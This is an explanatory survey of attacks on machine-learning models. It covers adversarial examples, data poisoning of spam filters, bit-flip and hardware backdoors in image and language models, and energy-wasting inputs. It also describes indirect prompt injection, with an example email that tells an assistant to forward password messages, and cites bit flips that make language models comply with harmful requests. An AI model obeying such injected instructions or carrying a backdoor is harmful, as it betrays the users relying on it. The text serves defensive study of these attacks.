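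Even an untrained network can be deceived. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) shows that small, carefully chosen changes to the input can reverse the output of a network with random weights, and that a step along the gradient finds them. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how networks are built rather than from training data. In a trained network, the attack may also exploit something the network learned from its data.

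### Features or bugs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many attacks exploit patterns that really do help a model classify ordinary images. They use "feature" in a broader sense than a single number in the input, for any quantity g(x) that one can calculate from it, such as how furry an animal looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, and each feature scaled to have an average of zero, they define two properties:

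- A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so the average of y · g(x) is above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has made the worst permitted change, so the average of the minimum of y · g(x + d) is also above zero.

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label by slightly changing the input. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

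To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a standard classifier. Then they took each training image, picked a target class, altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled the altered image with that class. A person looking at the new collection would see a dog labelled "cat" and think it was a mistake. Finally, they trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

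| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test, even though its accuracy is lower. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible signs of a dog will label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from the faint patterns the attack had added, and these patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

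In a second experiment, they built a training set that contained mainly the features used by an attack-resistant model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

### What the critics found

The online journal *Distill* published a series of replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features. He calculated that when the target classes were random, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answered that choosing the target classes by a fixed rule guards against this, because the robust features then point to the wrong label.

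Eric Wallace objected that the second classifier might just be copying the first, which had in effect supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept that something is passed on, but point out that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the weights. It must be copying features, and these must be useful on real images for the second classifier to do well on them.

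Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples that rarely fool other models. He trained ten other classifiers for the same task and looked for changes that pushed the attacked model towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the right answer. These examples fooled the attacked model 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas examples from a standard attack fooled the new model 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his examples, the resulting classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels, which showed that it had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

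He also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could separate the two classes even if an attacker changed every pixel by nearly half the distance from black to white. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change about a ninetieth of that size was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after a single pass through the data.

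Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing bugs will not be enough, because an attacker can still use the non-robust features. This seems right, but it means the original paper's title overstates its argument. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and describes "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

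Researchers still disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides them into small patterns tied to robust features, as fine texture might be to visible fur, and patterns that are accidents of data collection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, under which a real feature should also help a model learn good general representations of images.

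Artefacts fall between real patterns and random noise. They are regular patterns that an instrument creates as it processes what it records. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, can reveal where the sun was, although no such shape was in the sky. Some non-robust features may likewise come from the way networks transform images. They could predict labels quite well and still mislead anyone who doesn't know their origin. High accuracy alone doesn't show whether a feature is an artefact, but researchers could check whether it also appears in models built in very different ways.

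### Why one input fools many models

An adversarial example that fools one model often fools another with a different architecture and training data. This is called transfer. Adversarial examples can transfer between models trained from scratch, whereas Wang and colleagues reused bit flips on models built from the same language model.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights in the directions that matter, so a change to an input that deceives one also deceives the others. They altered images of digits to deceive a deep network, then gave them to a much simpler linear one. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Combining models did not help much, since changes designed for a single member of a group of twelve networks still gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%.

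Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to features that models share. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack that reverses one of these patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images and found that the ones that learned most from the images were also the easiest to fool with examples made for the original model. Nakkiran's examples fit this account, since they carry no useful features and hardly transfer.

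Transfer matters to attackers who can't see a model's weights. They can train a substitute model, use its gradient to craft inputs, and then try those inputs on the target. They may not need to query the target while they prepare.

### Does a deceived model work as trained?

A deceived model still does its arithmetic exactly as trained, because nobody has altered its weights. The 100-feature classifier correctly calculates a score of −0.2 for the altered input, and any clean copy would calculate the same number. Restoring the weights from a backup would change nothing.

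Crafted inputs almost never turn up by chance, so they often have little effect on the average error that training lowers. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" for a related reason. A classifier that labels a dog as a cat because of a faint pattern is using evidence that predicted cats in its training data. The label is a mistake only by the human standard that images which look the same to people should get the same label.

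But some models are trained to classify crafted inputs correctly, so when they get one wrong, they fail at a task they were trained to do. In this method, called adversarial training, developers add crafted inputs, with their correct labels, to the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise instead left the error at 86% or more. Vassilev and colleagues still described defence against crafted inputs as an unsolved challenge in 2025, and noted that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

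A model can work as trained and still fail at its purpose. A car maker wants a model that recognises stop signs, including dirty and vandalised ones. If the model labels a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign, it has correctly computed the function it learned, but that function is wrong for the job. The model is like a program that runs exactly as written but contains a design error. Saying that it "works as trained" helps locate the fault, because it rules out damage to the weights, but does not excuse the mistake.

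### Instructions hidden in documents

Attackers can also craft inputs for language models. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the attacker, who in this case is the user, draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing, much as a clean and an altered photograph show the same dog.

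In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in a document that the model will process for the user. An assistant built on a language model typically combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any relevant documents into one input. Labels may mark where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it has learned to, and no fixed rule stops it from following an instruction in a document.

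Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails. One email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward all messages about passwords to an outside address. If the model treats this as an instruction and the assistant has permission to send email, it may forward them. The user might never open the email that caused the problem.

The attack fits the notation for a targeted attack, where the input x is everything the model receives, d is the sentence the attacker added, and t is the action the attacker wants. The attack doesn't change the weights, and the assistant works normally for users whose documents contain no such sentence. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless classify evasion as an attack on predictive systems and prompt injection as an attack on generative ones. They also attribute a wider range of effects to indirect prompt injection, including breaches of privacy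 and availability.

An altered image exploits a sensitivity that developers did not intend and may not know about, whereas prompt injection exploits the ability to follow instructions, which developers trained into the model on purpose. The model may interpret the injected sentence correctly and err only in acting on it. An image classifier could ignore patterns that people can't see and still do its job, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, but an assistant that ignored all instructions would be useless.

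This also makes the attack easier to prepare. The attacker can write the instruction in plain language, without computing a gradient or knowing the weights, and try the same sentence on several assistants, because their developers have trained all of them to follow instructions. The sentence is usually readable, so a person who saw it might well recognise the attack, but attackers can hide it, for instance in white text on a white page.

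Errors are also harder to define when the input is a document. People can look at an altered photograph and agree on the right label, but the right response to a document depends on what the user has authorised. If the user asks the assistant to carry out the steps in an attached file, it should follow them, but it should not act on the same words in an unsolicited email. A limit on the size of d cannot capture this difference, because the text may be identical in both cases.

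## What separates the two: access, breadth, harm and persistence

Corrupting the memory that holds a car's machine-learning model can affect how the car reads many signs, and may leave the model useless until somebody repairs it. Stickers on a stop sign alter the model's input instead. They affect only pictures of that sign, cause an error that suits the attacker, and stop mattering once the car has passed.

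Asking whether an attack damages or deceives a model therefore runs four questions together:

- What does the attacker change, the model or its input?
- How many inputs does the model get wrong as a result?
- Does the model become useless, or does it make errors that suit the attacker?
- Do the errors continue after the attacker's input has gone?

Access, breadth, harm and persistence usually go together, so one word seems to cover all four, but some attacks can differ from this pattern. A "universal" change, applied to different images, causes errors on most of them without touching the model's weights. A brief disturbance to a chip's voltage interferes with the model's operation but may spoil only one calculation.

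### The Berkeley taxonomy

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, separated most of these questions early, in a taxonomy they first published in 2006. In the fuller version, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack uses control over training data to affect what the model learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits errors that the model already makes.
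- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the model (false negatives). An availability attack usually makes the model block legitimate items (false positives).
- Specificity. A targeted attack focuses on a particular item, and an indiscriminate attack covers a wide class of them.

Barreno and colleagues treat the three axes as independent, so two options on each give at least eight classes of attack. They add that each axis, especially specificity, is a spectrum. Huang and colleagues kept the axes in their 2011 revision and added privacy as a third kind of security violation.

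The spam examples in the 2010 version show how influence and security violation combine:

| | Spam gets through (integrity) | The victim misses real email (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker affects training (causative) | Harmless emails containing an advert's words teach the filter to accept the advert | Spam full of ordinary words teaches the filter to block ordinary email |
| The attacker does not affect training (exploratory) | A spammer disguises the words that give spam away | Spam sent in the victim's name brings a flood of replies that buries real messages |

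For the top-left cell, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who wants to send the advert "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message with the same words in a different order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't tell the two apart. If it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it is more likely to accept the advert later.

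The bottom-right cell is the weakest of the four, because the filter in that example may make no mistakes. Barreno and colleagues say that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon. They suspect that someone who wants to block a service but can't affect its training has easier ways to do it. The axes are independent in that any combination is possible, but attackers use some combinations more often than others.

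The three axes also don't match the four questions exactly. Influence covers only training data, so a bit flip in a deployed model fits neither option, because it changes what the model computes without affecting training. The emphasis on false positives and false negatives suits a filter, which sorts items into harmful and harmless, better than a model that reads road signs. Specificity describes what the attacker intends, which may differ from the number of inputs affected. A spammer who tries many adverts and doesn't care which one gets through is making an indiscriminate attack, even if the filter misclassifies only one email. None of the axes measures how long the effect lasts.

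### One route, different breadth

SpamBayes, a free spam filter, is a good test of whether access and breadth are separate. It scores each word by how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate email. To classify a message, it combines the scores of the most informative words and labels the message "spam", "ham" (legitimate) or "unsure".

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described two attacks on a spam filter. Both rely on the victim retraining the filter on recent email, including email from the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels, because the attack emails really are spam. The victim correctly labels them, and the filter learns to associate their words with spam.

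In the dictionary attack, each email contains a huge list of words, such as the 98,568 entries in an English dictionary. After training on a few of these emails, the filter counts nearly every word as evidence of spam and blocks ordinary email. In the focused attack, the emails contain only words that the attacker expects in one particular message. A dishonest contractor might include the names of a rival company, its products and its staff, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid.

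Nelson and colleagues show that these are two versions of the same attack. The attacker wants to choose words that raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate email as much as possible. Two properties of the filter make this easy:

1. Adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word.
2. Raising a word's score never lowers the spam score of a message that contains it.

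Extra words therefore never weaken the attack, although they make the attack email longer. An attacker who knows nothing about the next legitimate email should include every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. One who knows exactly what that email will say needs only the words in it. An attacker with partial knowledge, such as the victim's language, profession or usual jargon, can choose words accordingly. The breadth of the attack depends on how much the attacker knows, but the route is the same in each case.

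Barreno and colleagues later measured both attacks on training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Attack emails made up 1% of each set. The dictionary attack had three versions, which used words from an English dictionary, common words from Usenet discussion groups, or every possible word. No real attacker could send the last version, which is an ideal case.

| Attack | Tested on | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
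|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All legitimate email | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | All legitimate email | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | All legitimate email | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | All legitimate email | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | The target email | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused, all the words guessed | The target email | 0% | 14% | 86% |

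The Usenet list did more harm than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Under all three dictionary attacks, the filter also labelled at least 98% of spam correctly, compared with 80% without an attack, because it labelled almost everything as spam.

The 1% figure understates the size of these attacks because each dictionary email is enormous. Nelson and colleagues calculated that when Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages in their experiment, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original email combined. Anyone who checked message sizes would probably notice them. The strength of the focused attack varied with the set-up. In the 2008 experiments, when the attacker had guessed half the words in the target email, adding 100 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time.

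A defence that Barreno and colleagues tested gives a rough measure of breadth. They trained small filters with and without each new email, checked both on a set of other messages, and rejected any email that noticeably reduced accuracy. This removed every dictionary email, but only 7% of the focused emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The words in the target email also occur in other messages, so a focused attack does some general harm, but usually too little for the test to detect.

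The dictionary attack clearly damages the filter, because it makes the filter worse on ordinary email in general. The focused attack also changes the filter through its training data, but the filter may work almost as well as before on every message but one. Someone who knows only that the attacker poisoned the training data can't tell which attack took place.

### One route, opposite harms

Attackers can also use the same route to cause different kinds of harm. Barreno and colleagues describe two attacks on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer viruses from samples of malicious network traffic. In both, the attacker adds irrelevant features to the malicious samples that the system trains on.

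In the "red herring" attack, Polygraph learns to treat the added features as a necessary part of the virus. The attacker then sends a version without them, and the system lets it through. In the "correlated outlier" attack, the added features also occur in harmless traffic, so the system starts to block that traffic and becomes a nuisance to its owner. The attacks exploit different learning methods within Polygraph, but both require the same kind of access.

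Even a useless model can help an attacker. Nelson and colleagues expect that a victim whose filter blocks too much legitimate email will switch it off and then see the spammer's adverts. Since an attacker may profit whether a model has become useless or is making errors that suit them, it helps to look at the pattern of its outputs to tell which has happened.

The published categories are not always consistent on this. Barreno and colleagues class both SpamBayes attacks as availability attacks because both block legitimate email. Huang and colleagues kept that classification in 2011, although their own definition requires the system to become effectively unusable, and losing one email to a focused attack hardly meets that standard.

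### How NIST and MITRE classify attacks

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. By these definitions, the focused attack on SpamBayes looks more like an integrity violation, because the filter still serves its users but makes the one error the attacker wants.

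For predictive systems, such as classifiers, they link each goal to the access an attacker would need. The main links are:

| What the attacker controls | Availability breakdown | Integrity violation |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Data poisoning | Targeted poisoning |
| The model's weights | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Inputs to the deployed model | None listed | Evasion |
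| Queries only | Inputs that use up computing time | Evasion without knowledge of the weights |

An attacker can achieve either goal by poisoning the training data or by controlling the weights, so a defender cannot tell how the attacker got in just by knowing whether the attack targeted availability or integrity. Evasion appears only under integrity, which fits the usual picture of deception. In generative systems, however, prompt injection appears under both goals.

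Vassilev and colleagues also limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the platforms where models run to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Rowhammer is hard to place under this division because it attacks a memory chip but can change a model. It can flip bits in any data stored in memory, and when a flipped bit belongs to a weight, the model changes. If a company assigns machine-learning attacks to one team and hardware attacks to another, neither team might be watching for it. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, but the latest edition is still the one from March 2025.

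MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, updates regularly, has a different structure. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, which are the ways to achieve them. Four techniques in the 2026.07 version are especially relevant here:

- Evade AI Model: the attacker crafts data that the model can't identify correctly, or uses a deepfake to fool it.
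- Erode AI Model Integrity: the attacker uses adversarial inputs to degrade the model's performance, so that people gradually lose confidence in it.
- Denial of AI Service: the attacker sends a flood of requests, or inputs that waste a lot of computing power.
- Poison AI Model: the attacker changes the weights directly or interferes with training.

Three of these work through inputs, but only evasion resembles a single deceptive picture or email. Someone who keeps sending crafted inputs to a content filter could make it so unreliable that its owner abandons it, without changing its weights. MITRE notes under Poison AI Model that the attacker may target particular categories or topics, or try to reduce performance in general. The two SpamBayes attacks differ in breadth in the same way.

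In this catalogue, MITRE uses "integrity" to mean the reliability of a model's performance over time, which differs from the term's meanings in the US statute and the NIST taxonomy. Two reports of a "loss of integrity" could therefore describe very different events.

### How long the effect lasts

A change to a model's weights lasts until somebody restores them. If the change is a bit flip in working memory, reloading the model from an intact file removes it. An attack through the input usually affects the model only while it processes that input, but the input itself can persist. Stickers on a stop sign, for example, may fool every passing car that uses the same model until somebody removes them, though only while the sign is in view.

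Retraining can turn an input into a lasting change to the model. The attack emails against SpamBayes arrive in the inbox like any others. If the victim deletes them after the filter has trained on them, the filter keeps the word scores it learned. MITRE warns that the effects of poisoned data may remain in a model after the data is no longer accessible.

Huang and colleagues describe a gradual attack on a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network starts by sending a little extra traffic along it, then increases the amount each week. The detector comes to treat large swings on that route as normal and fails to detect the flood. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to spot.

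How long such an effect lasts depends partly on which data the owner uses for retraining. A detector retrained only on recent traffic may recover some time after the attacker stops. But if the owner keeps every old message in a spam filter's training set, the attack emails will continue to affect the filter each time the owner retrains it.

MITRE lists "persistence" as a tactic, but uses the word for an attacker's continued access to a system. Manipulating a model is one way to keep that access. The model might still give everyone else correct answers, so persistence in this sense doesn't mean that errors continue.

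### The clean-copy comparison

Access is the easiest of the four questions to test. If the owner has kept a verified, untouched copy of the model, an investigator can take an input that caused a suspicious error in the deployed model, run it on the copy, and see whether the error recurs. In the notation f(x; w), this keeps the input x fixed and replaces the deployed weights w with the original ones.

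If the clean copy makes the same error, the input is enough to cause it, and restoring the weights would not help. If it gives the right answer, the deployed model or its operation must differ in some way. The investigator should then suspect tampering, although an accidental hardware fault can have the same effect.

For example, a clean copy of the 100-feature classifier gives the crafted input the same wrong label, but it correctly labels the unaltered input that the damaged classifier got wrong.

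Even when a clean copy of the model repeats the error, there may have been no attack, because a clean copy also repeats every mistake the model makes on ordinary inputs. To find out whether somebody crafted the input, the investigator has to examine it, for instance by looking for stickers on the sign or hidden text in a document.

An error that recurs on a clean copy also doesn't prove that the deployed model is intact. If an attacker gave the crafted input to the damaged classifier, both it and the clean copy would label the input −1, so comparing labels would miss the damage. Comparing scores would reveal it, because the damaged classifier's score is about −1,060 and the clean copy's is about −0.2. Investigators should therefore compare the scores or probabilities behind an answer where they can. Even flipping the sign of one weight, which leaves 92% of this classifier's labels unchanged,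 shifts the score of every ordinary input by 0.2.

One of the comparison's three assumptions is that the model's outputs are repeatable. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose a clean model obeys a hidden instruction in 20% of runs. A single run on the clean copy would probably not reproduce the error, and the investigator might wrongly suspect tampering. In 20 runs, the chance of never seeing the error falls to about 1%. The investigator therefore has to compare how often each version makes the error. Rounding differences between two kinds of processor can also change a label when the score is very close to the boundary.

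Another assumption is that both versions run with the same settings and receive exactly the same input. A new photograph of the stop sign is a different input because the light and angle have changed. For a language model, the input is everything it received, including any earlier conversation, so the owner needs a complete record. Reducing the precision of one version's weights may also change its answers.

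But the investigator must check any settings copied from the deployed system. Some model files contain a template that turns a user's request into the full text the model processes, and MITRE describes attacks on these templates. An attacker who changes the template can insert hidden instructions into every request without altering any weights. If the investigator reuses that template with the clean weights, the error will recur and the user's input will seem to be the cause. The clean copy should therefore include verified versions of the template and any other software that prepares the input.

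Finally, the copy must be older than any tampering. A backup of SpamBayes made after the poisoned training has the same distorted word scores as the filter in use, so it will block the same legitimate email. Likewise, if a model acquired a backdoor during training, every later copy has it too. A cryptographic checksum can confirm that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded, but not that the model was sound at the time.

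If a model keeps learning, an older copy also lacks any legitimate training done since it was saved. If last month's spam filter accepts an email that today's filter wrongly blocks, the cause may be an attack or a month of ordinary email. To find out, the investigator would have to retrain the old copy on that month's messages, leaving out the suspicious ones, and check whether it still blocks the email.

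## Hard cases: tampering that misleads and inputs that disable

In the simplest cases, an attacker who changes a model makes it generally unreliable, while one who changes only the input causes a particular error, but other combinations are possible. The table sorts the main attacks by what the attacker changes and the result.

| What the attacker changes | General failure | Chosen error |
|---|---|---|
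| The model | Indiscriminate bit flips | Targeted bit flips, backdoors |
| Only the input | Slowdown attacks, blinded sensors | Adversarial examples, prompt injection, spoofed sensors |

Indiscriminate bit flips are the clearest example of damaging a model, and adversarial examples are what people usually mean by deceiving one. The hard cases are altered models that mislead their users and intact models that an input makes slow or useless. Poisoned training data is also hard to classify, because it is an input to training but changes the model.

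### Choosing a model's wrong answers

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, looked for bit flips that would make a language model answer two questions falsely without changing its other answers. The questions were who the first US president was and what the world's highest mountain is. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models, the target answers were William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo.

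The search resembles those for general damage, but it ranks flips by how much they should raise the probability of the words in the false answers. It also measures how much each promising flip harms the model on unrelated material, usually a test of general knowledge, and keeps the flip that best balances the two effects. The search stops when the model gives both false answers.

Three to 14 flips were enough in three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. After the attack, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B still solved 81% of mathematical word problems in a test set. The main results include no scores for the untouched models, so the general harm is hard to judge. But Xu and colleagues measured 65.7% on the same kind of problems for an untouched 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the version that Guo and colleagues altered scored 65%. The attack therefore appears to have done little harm to Llama's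 arithmetic, though the two teams may have used different settings.

Plausible false answers took fewer flips than implausible ones. One flip made Qwen3-8B name Harrison, but it took eight to make it name "Sakiko", a Japanese name with no connection to the presidency. Two irrelevant answers together took 32 flips and left the model scoring 60% on the word problems, compared with 81% for two plausible answers.

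Those flips were all in the last layer, which converts the network's internal values into a score for each possible next word. When the researchers let the search choose bits anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four flips produced both false answers but reduced the model's score on the word problems to zero. They had meant to change two answers but also broke the model, so an attacker's intention does not determine which column of the table an attack belongs in.

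The 100-feature classifier from the earlier sections shows why bit flips are a clumsy way to change one answer. Suppose an attacker wants it to give the label −1 to the input that scores 0.4. Reversing the sign of a weight that matches this input's feature lowers the score by 0.2. Three reversals bring it to −0.2, but they also change the labels of about 12% of random inputs. An attacker who could make fine adjustments could instead move each of the 100 weights by 0.006 against the sign of the corresponding feature. This also brings the score to −0.2, but it changes only about 3% of other labels, nearly all of them for inputs that previously scored exactly zero.

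TFL tampers with the model but misleads the person who asks the question, who gets a fluent, plausible answer from a model that may handle most other questions normally. A clean copy would answer "George Washington", so comparing the two versions on that question would expose the tampering, but somebody would have to think to do it. A general test might show a difference too small to attract attention.

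The attacker must know all the weights and be able to run a program on the same machine. Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip the bits on a desktop computer with an older type of memory. Two questions provide only limited evidence of how well the method would work on others.

Tampering with a chosen effect doesn't always mislead a user. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, in which fewer than 25 bit flips made language models comply with harmful requests that a clean copy would normally refuse. The person making those requests may be the attacker, who then gets what they asked for.

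### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. With altered weights w′ and trigger d, the model gives an ordinary input x the correct label y, so f(x; w′) = y, but gives the same input with the trigger added the attacker's label t, so f(x + d; w′) = t. The attacker therefore has to alter the model once and then add the trigger to each input they want mislabeled.

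Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, used Rowhammer to install backdoors in running image classifiers. The trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, was meant to make the classifier label it "bird".

Rowhammer tends to flip other weak bits near the ones the attacker wants to flip. Earlier attacks chose the ideal flips first and worked less well because of the extra ones. When Roy and colleagues tried OneFlip, one of these earlier attacks, on real memory chips, the accuracy of the VGG-16 classifier fell from 93.3% to as low as 52.5%. Their method starts with a map of the weak bits in a particular chip. It tries different memory locations for each piece of the model, accounts for every resulting flip, and keeps the placement that most strengthens the backdoor without lowering accuracy too far.

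On all three memory chips tested, the trigger worked about 90% of the time or more, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The attack still did mild damage to the model as well as giving it a backdoor. The 8-bit version of ResNet-20 fell from 90.7% accuracy on ordinary images to an average of 85.4%, so its errors rose by more than half.

The clean-copy comparison can mislead here because the trigger is itself an adversarial example. Even without tampering, it fooled the 32-bit version of ResNet-20 on 49% of images and the 8-bit version on 62%. On one of the memory chips, the attack raised these figures to 90% and 95%. If an investigator tested a single triggered photograph, a clean copy would repeat the error at least half the time, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the deployed model was intact. With 20 photographs, the tampered model would get about 18 or 19 wrong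 and the clean copy about 10 to 12.

Reloading the model from disk removes the bit flips and the evidence of them. To keep that evidence, the owner would have to save the contents of the memory first.

HAMLOCK, an attack described in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026), splits a backdoor between the weights and the chip. The researchers changed the weights of at most three units so that those units produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. One hidden circuit in the chip detects the high values, and another raises the score of the label the attacker chose. The simplest version of the attack worked every time on the altered chip, but without that chip, the altered model misclassified less than 1% of triggered images.

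A clean copy on a clean chip would give the right label, so the comparison would show that something was wrong, but not where. Replacing the chip makes the error disappear, and replacing the weights should too. An investigator who tested the suspect weights on another computer would find almost nothing.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium, an American hardware-security company, demonstrated a more direct way to alter a model's answers. According to a CNN report published by Scripps News, its researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware advised a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

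In most cases, the attacker must first be able to reach one of two components over a network: a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing servers remotely). The owner must also have left certain security settings off. An attacker with access to the data processing unit can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Eclypsium says this takes less than a minute. Unlike Rowhammer, the attack does not depend on weak memory cells.

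Eclypsium used a platform made by Nvidia but says other hardware could be vulnerable too. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know about. The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security researcher who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attacks are fundamentally like others that write directly to memory, but saw no reason to doubt the results.

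An old method can still work if enough owners have left the protections off. It is unclear how many have, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that a recent attack through graphics cards works only if a memory protection is off, as it is by default.

The demonstration fits the same cell of the table as TFL, since the attacker changes the model and misleads the person who relies on it. The forecast about Taiwan would be harder to catch than the bad advice about chest pain, because a doctor could recognise the bad advice but nobody can check the forecast against a known right answer. The only way to detect the change may be to compare forecasts from many runs of the altered model with those from many runs of a clean copy. The news report does not cover how the altered models handled unrelated questions, so the attack may have done more general harm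 than the two examples suggest.

### Inputs that waste computing time

An attacker can also disable a service without changing the model or making it produce anything false. Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, crafted inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. This is possible because the amount of work can depend on the input. For instance, some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process.

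Inputs designed to drive up a model's energy use increased it by a factor of 10 to 200. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes them as leaving the model's predicted label unchanged. In one test, a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. The researchers' summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks*, suggests that attackers could use the method to drain phone batteries or impair self-driving cars' vision systems.

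The investigator has to compare the model's running time or energy use with that of a clean copy, because both would give the same label. If the clean copy is just as slow on the same hardware, the input is the cause.

Tampering can produce the same kind of slowdown. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few of the training updates can make the finished model use more energy on every input. The SkipSponge attack has a similar effect but changes the weights after training. In both cases, a clean copy of the model would use less energy on the same input.

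### Slowing down reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers measure the length of these steps in tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that some older systems already used more computation for some inputs than for others, but reasoning models give attackers a far wider range of computation to exploit.

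Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid decoy problems in text that a model retrieves to answer a question, such as a web page. The user asks something ordinary, the model works through the decoy as well, and the final answer is still right. If q is the user's question and z the retrieved text, the attacker looks for an altered text z* with two properties:

- R(q, z*), the number of reasoning tokens, is much larger than R(q, z).
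- The final answer stays about the same and does not mention the decoy.

On SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, the attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times. It would be hard to guess which decoys work best. For example, three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a simple Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

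The attack doesn't have to mislead the user, who gets a correct answer. The company that runs the application often bears the cost, because it pays for each token while its users pay a fixed price or nothing.

Other users may suffer too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that make other models reason at great length. Those models produced six or seven times as many tokens in response to these prompts as to ordinary requests. The researchers also simulated a service that limited each response to about 32,000 tokens. When malicious prompts made up 10% of the traffic, they took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the service handled only about half as many ordinary requests as before. A real company might notice and block the accounts responsible, which could reduce the harm.

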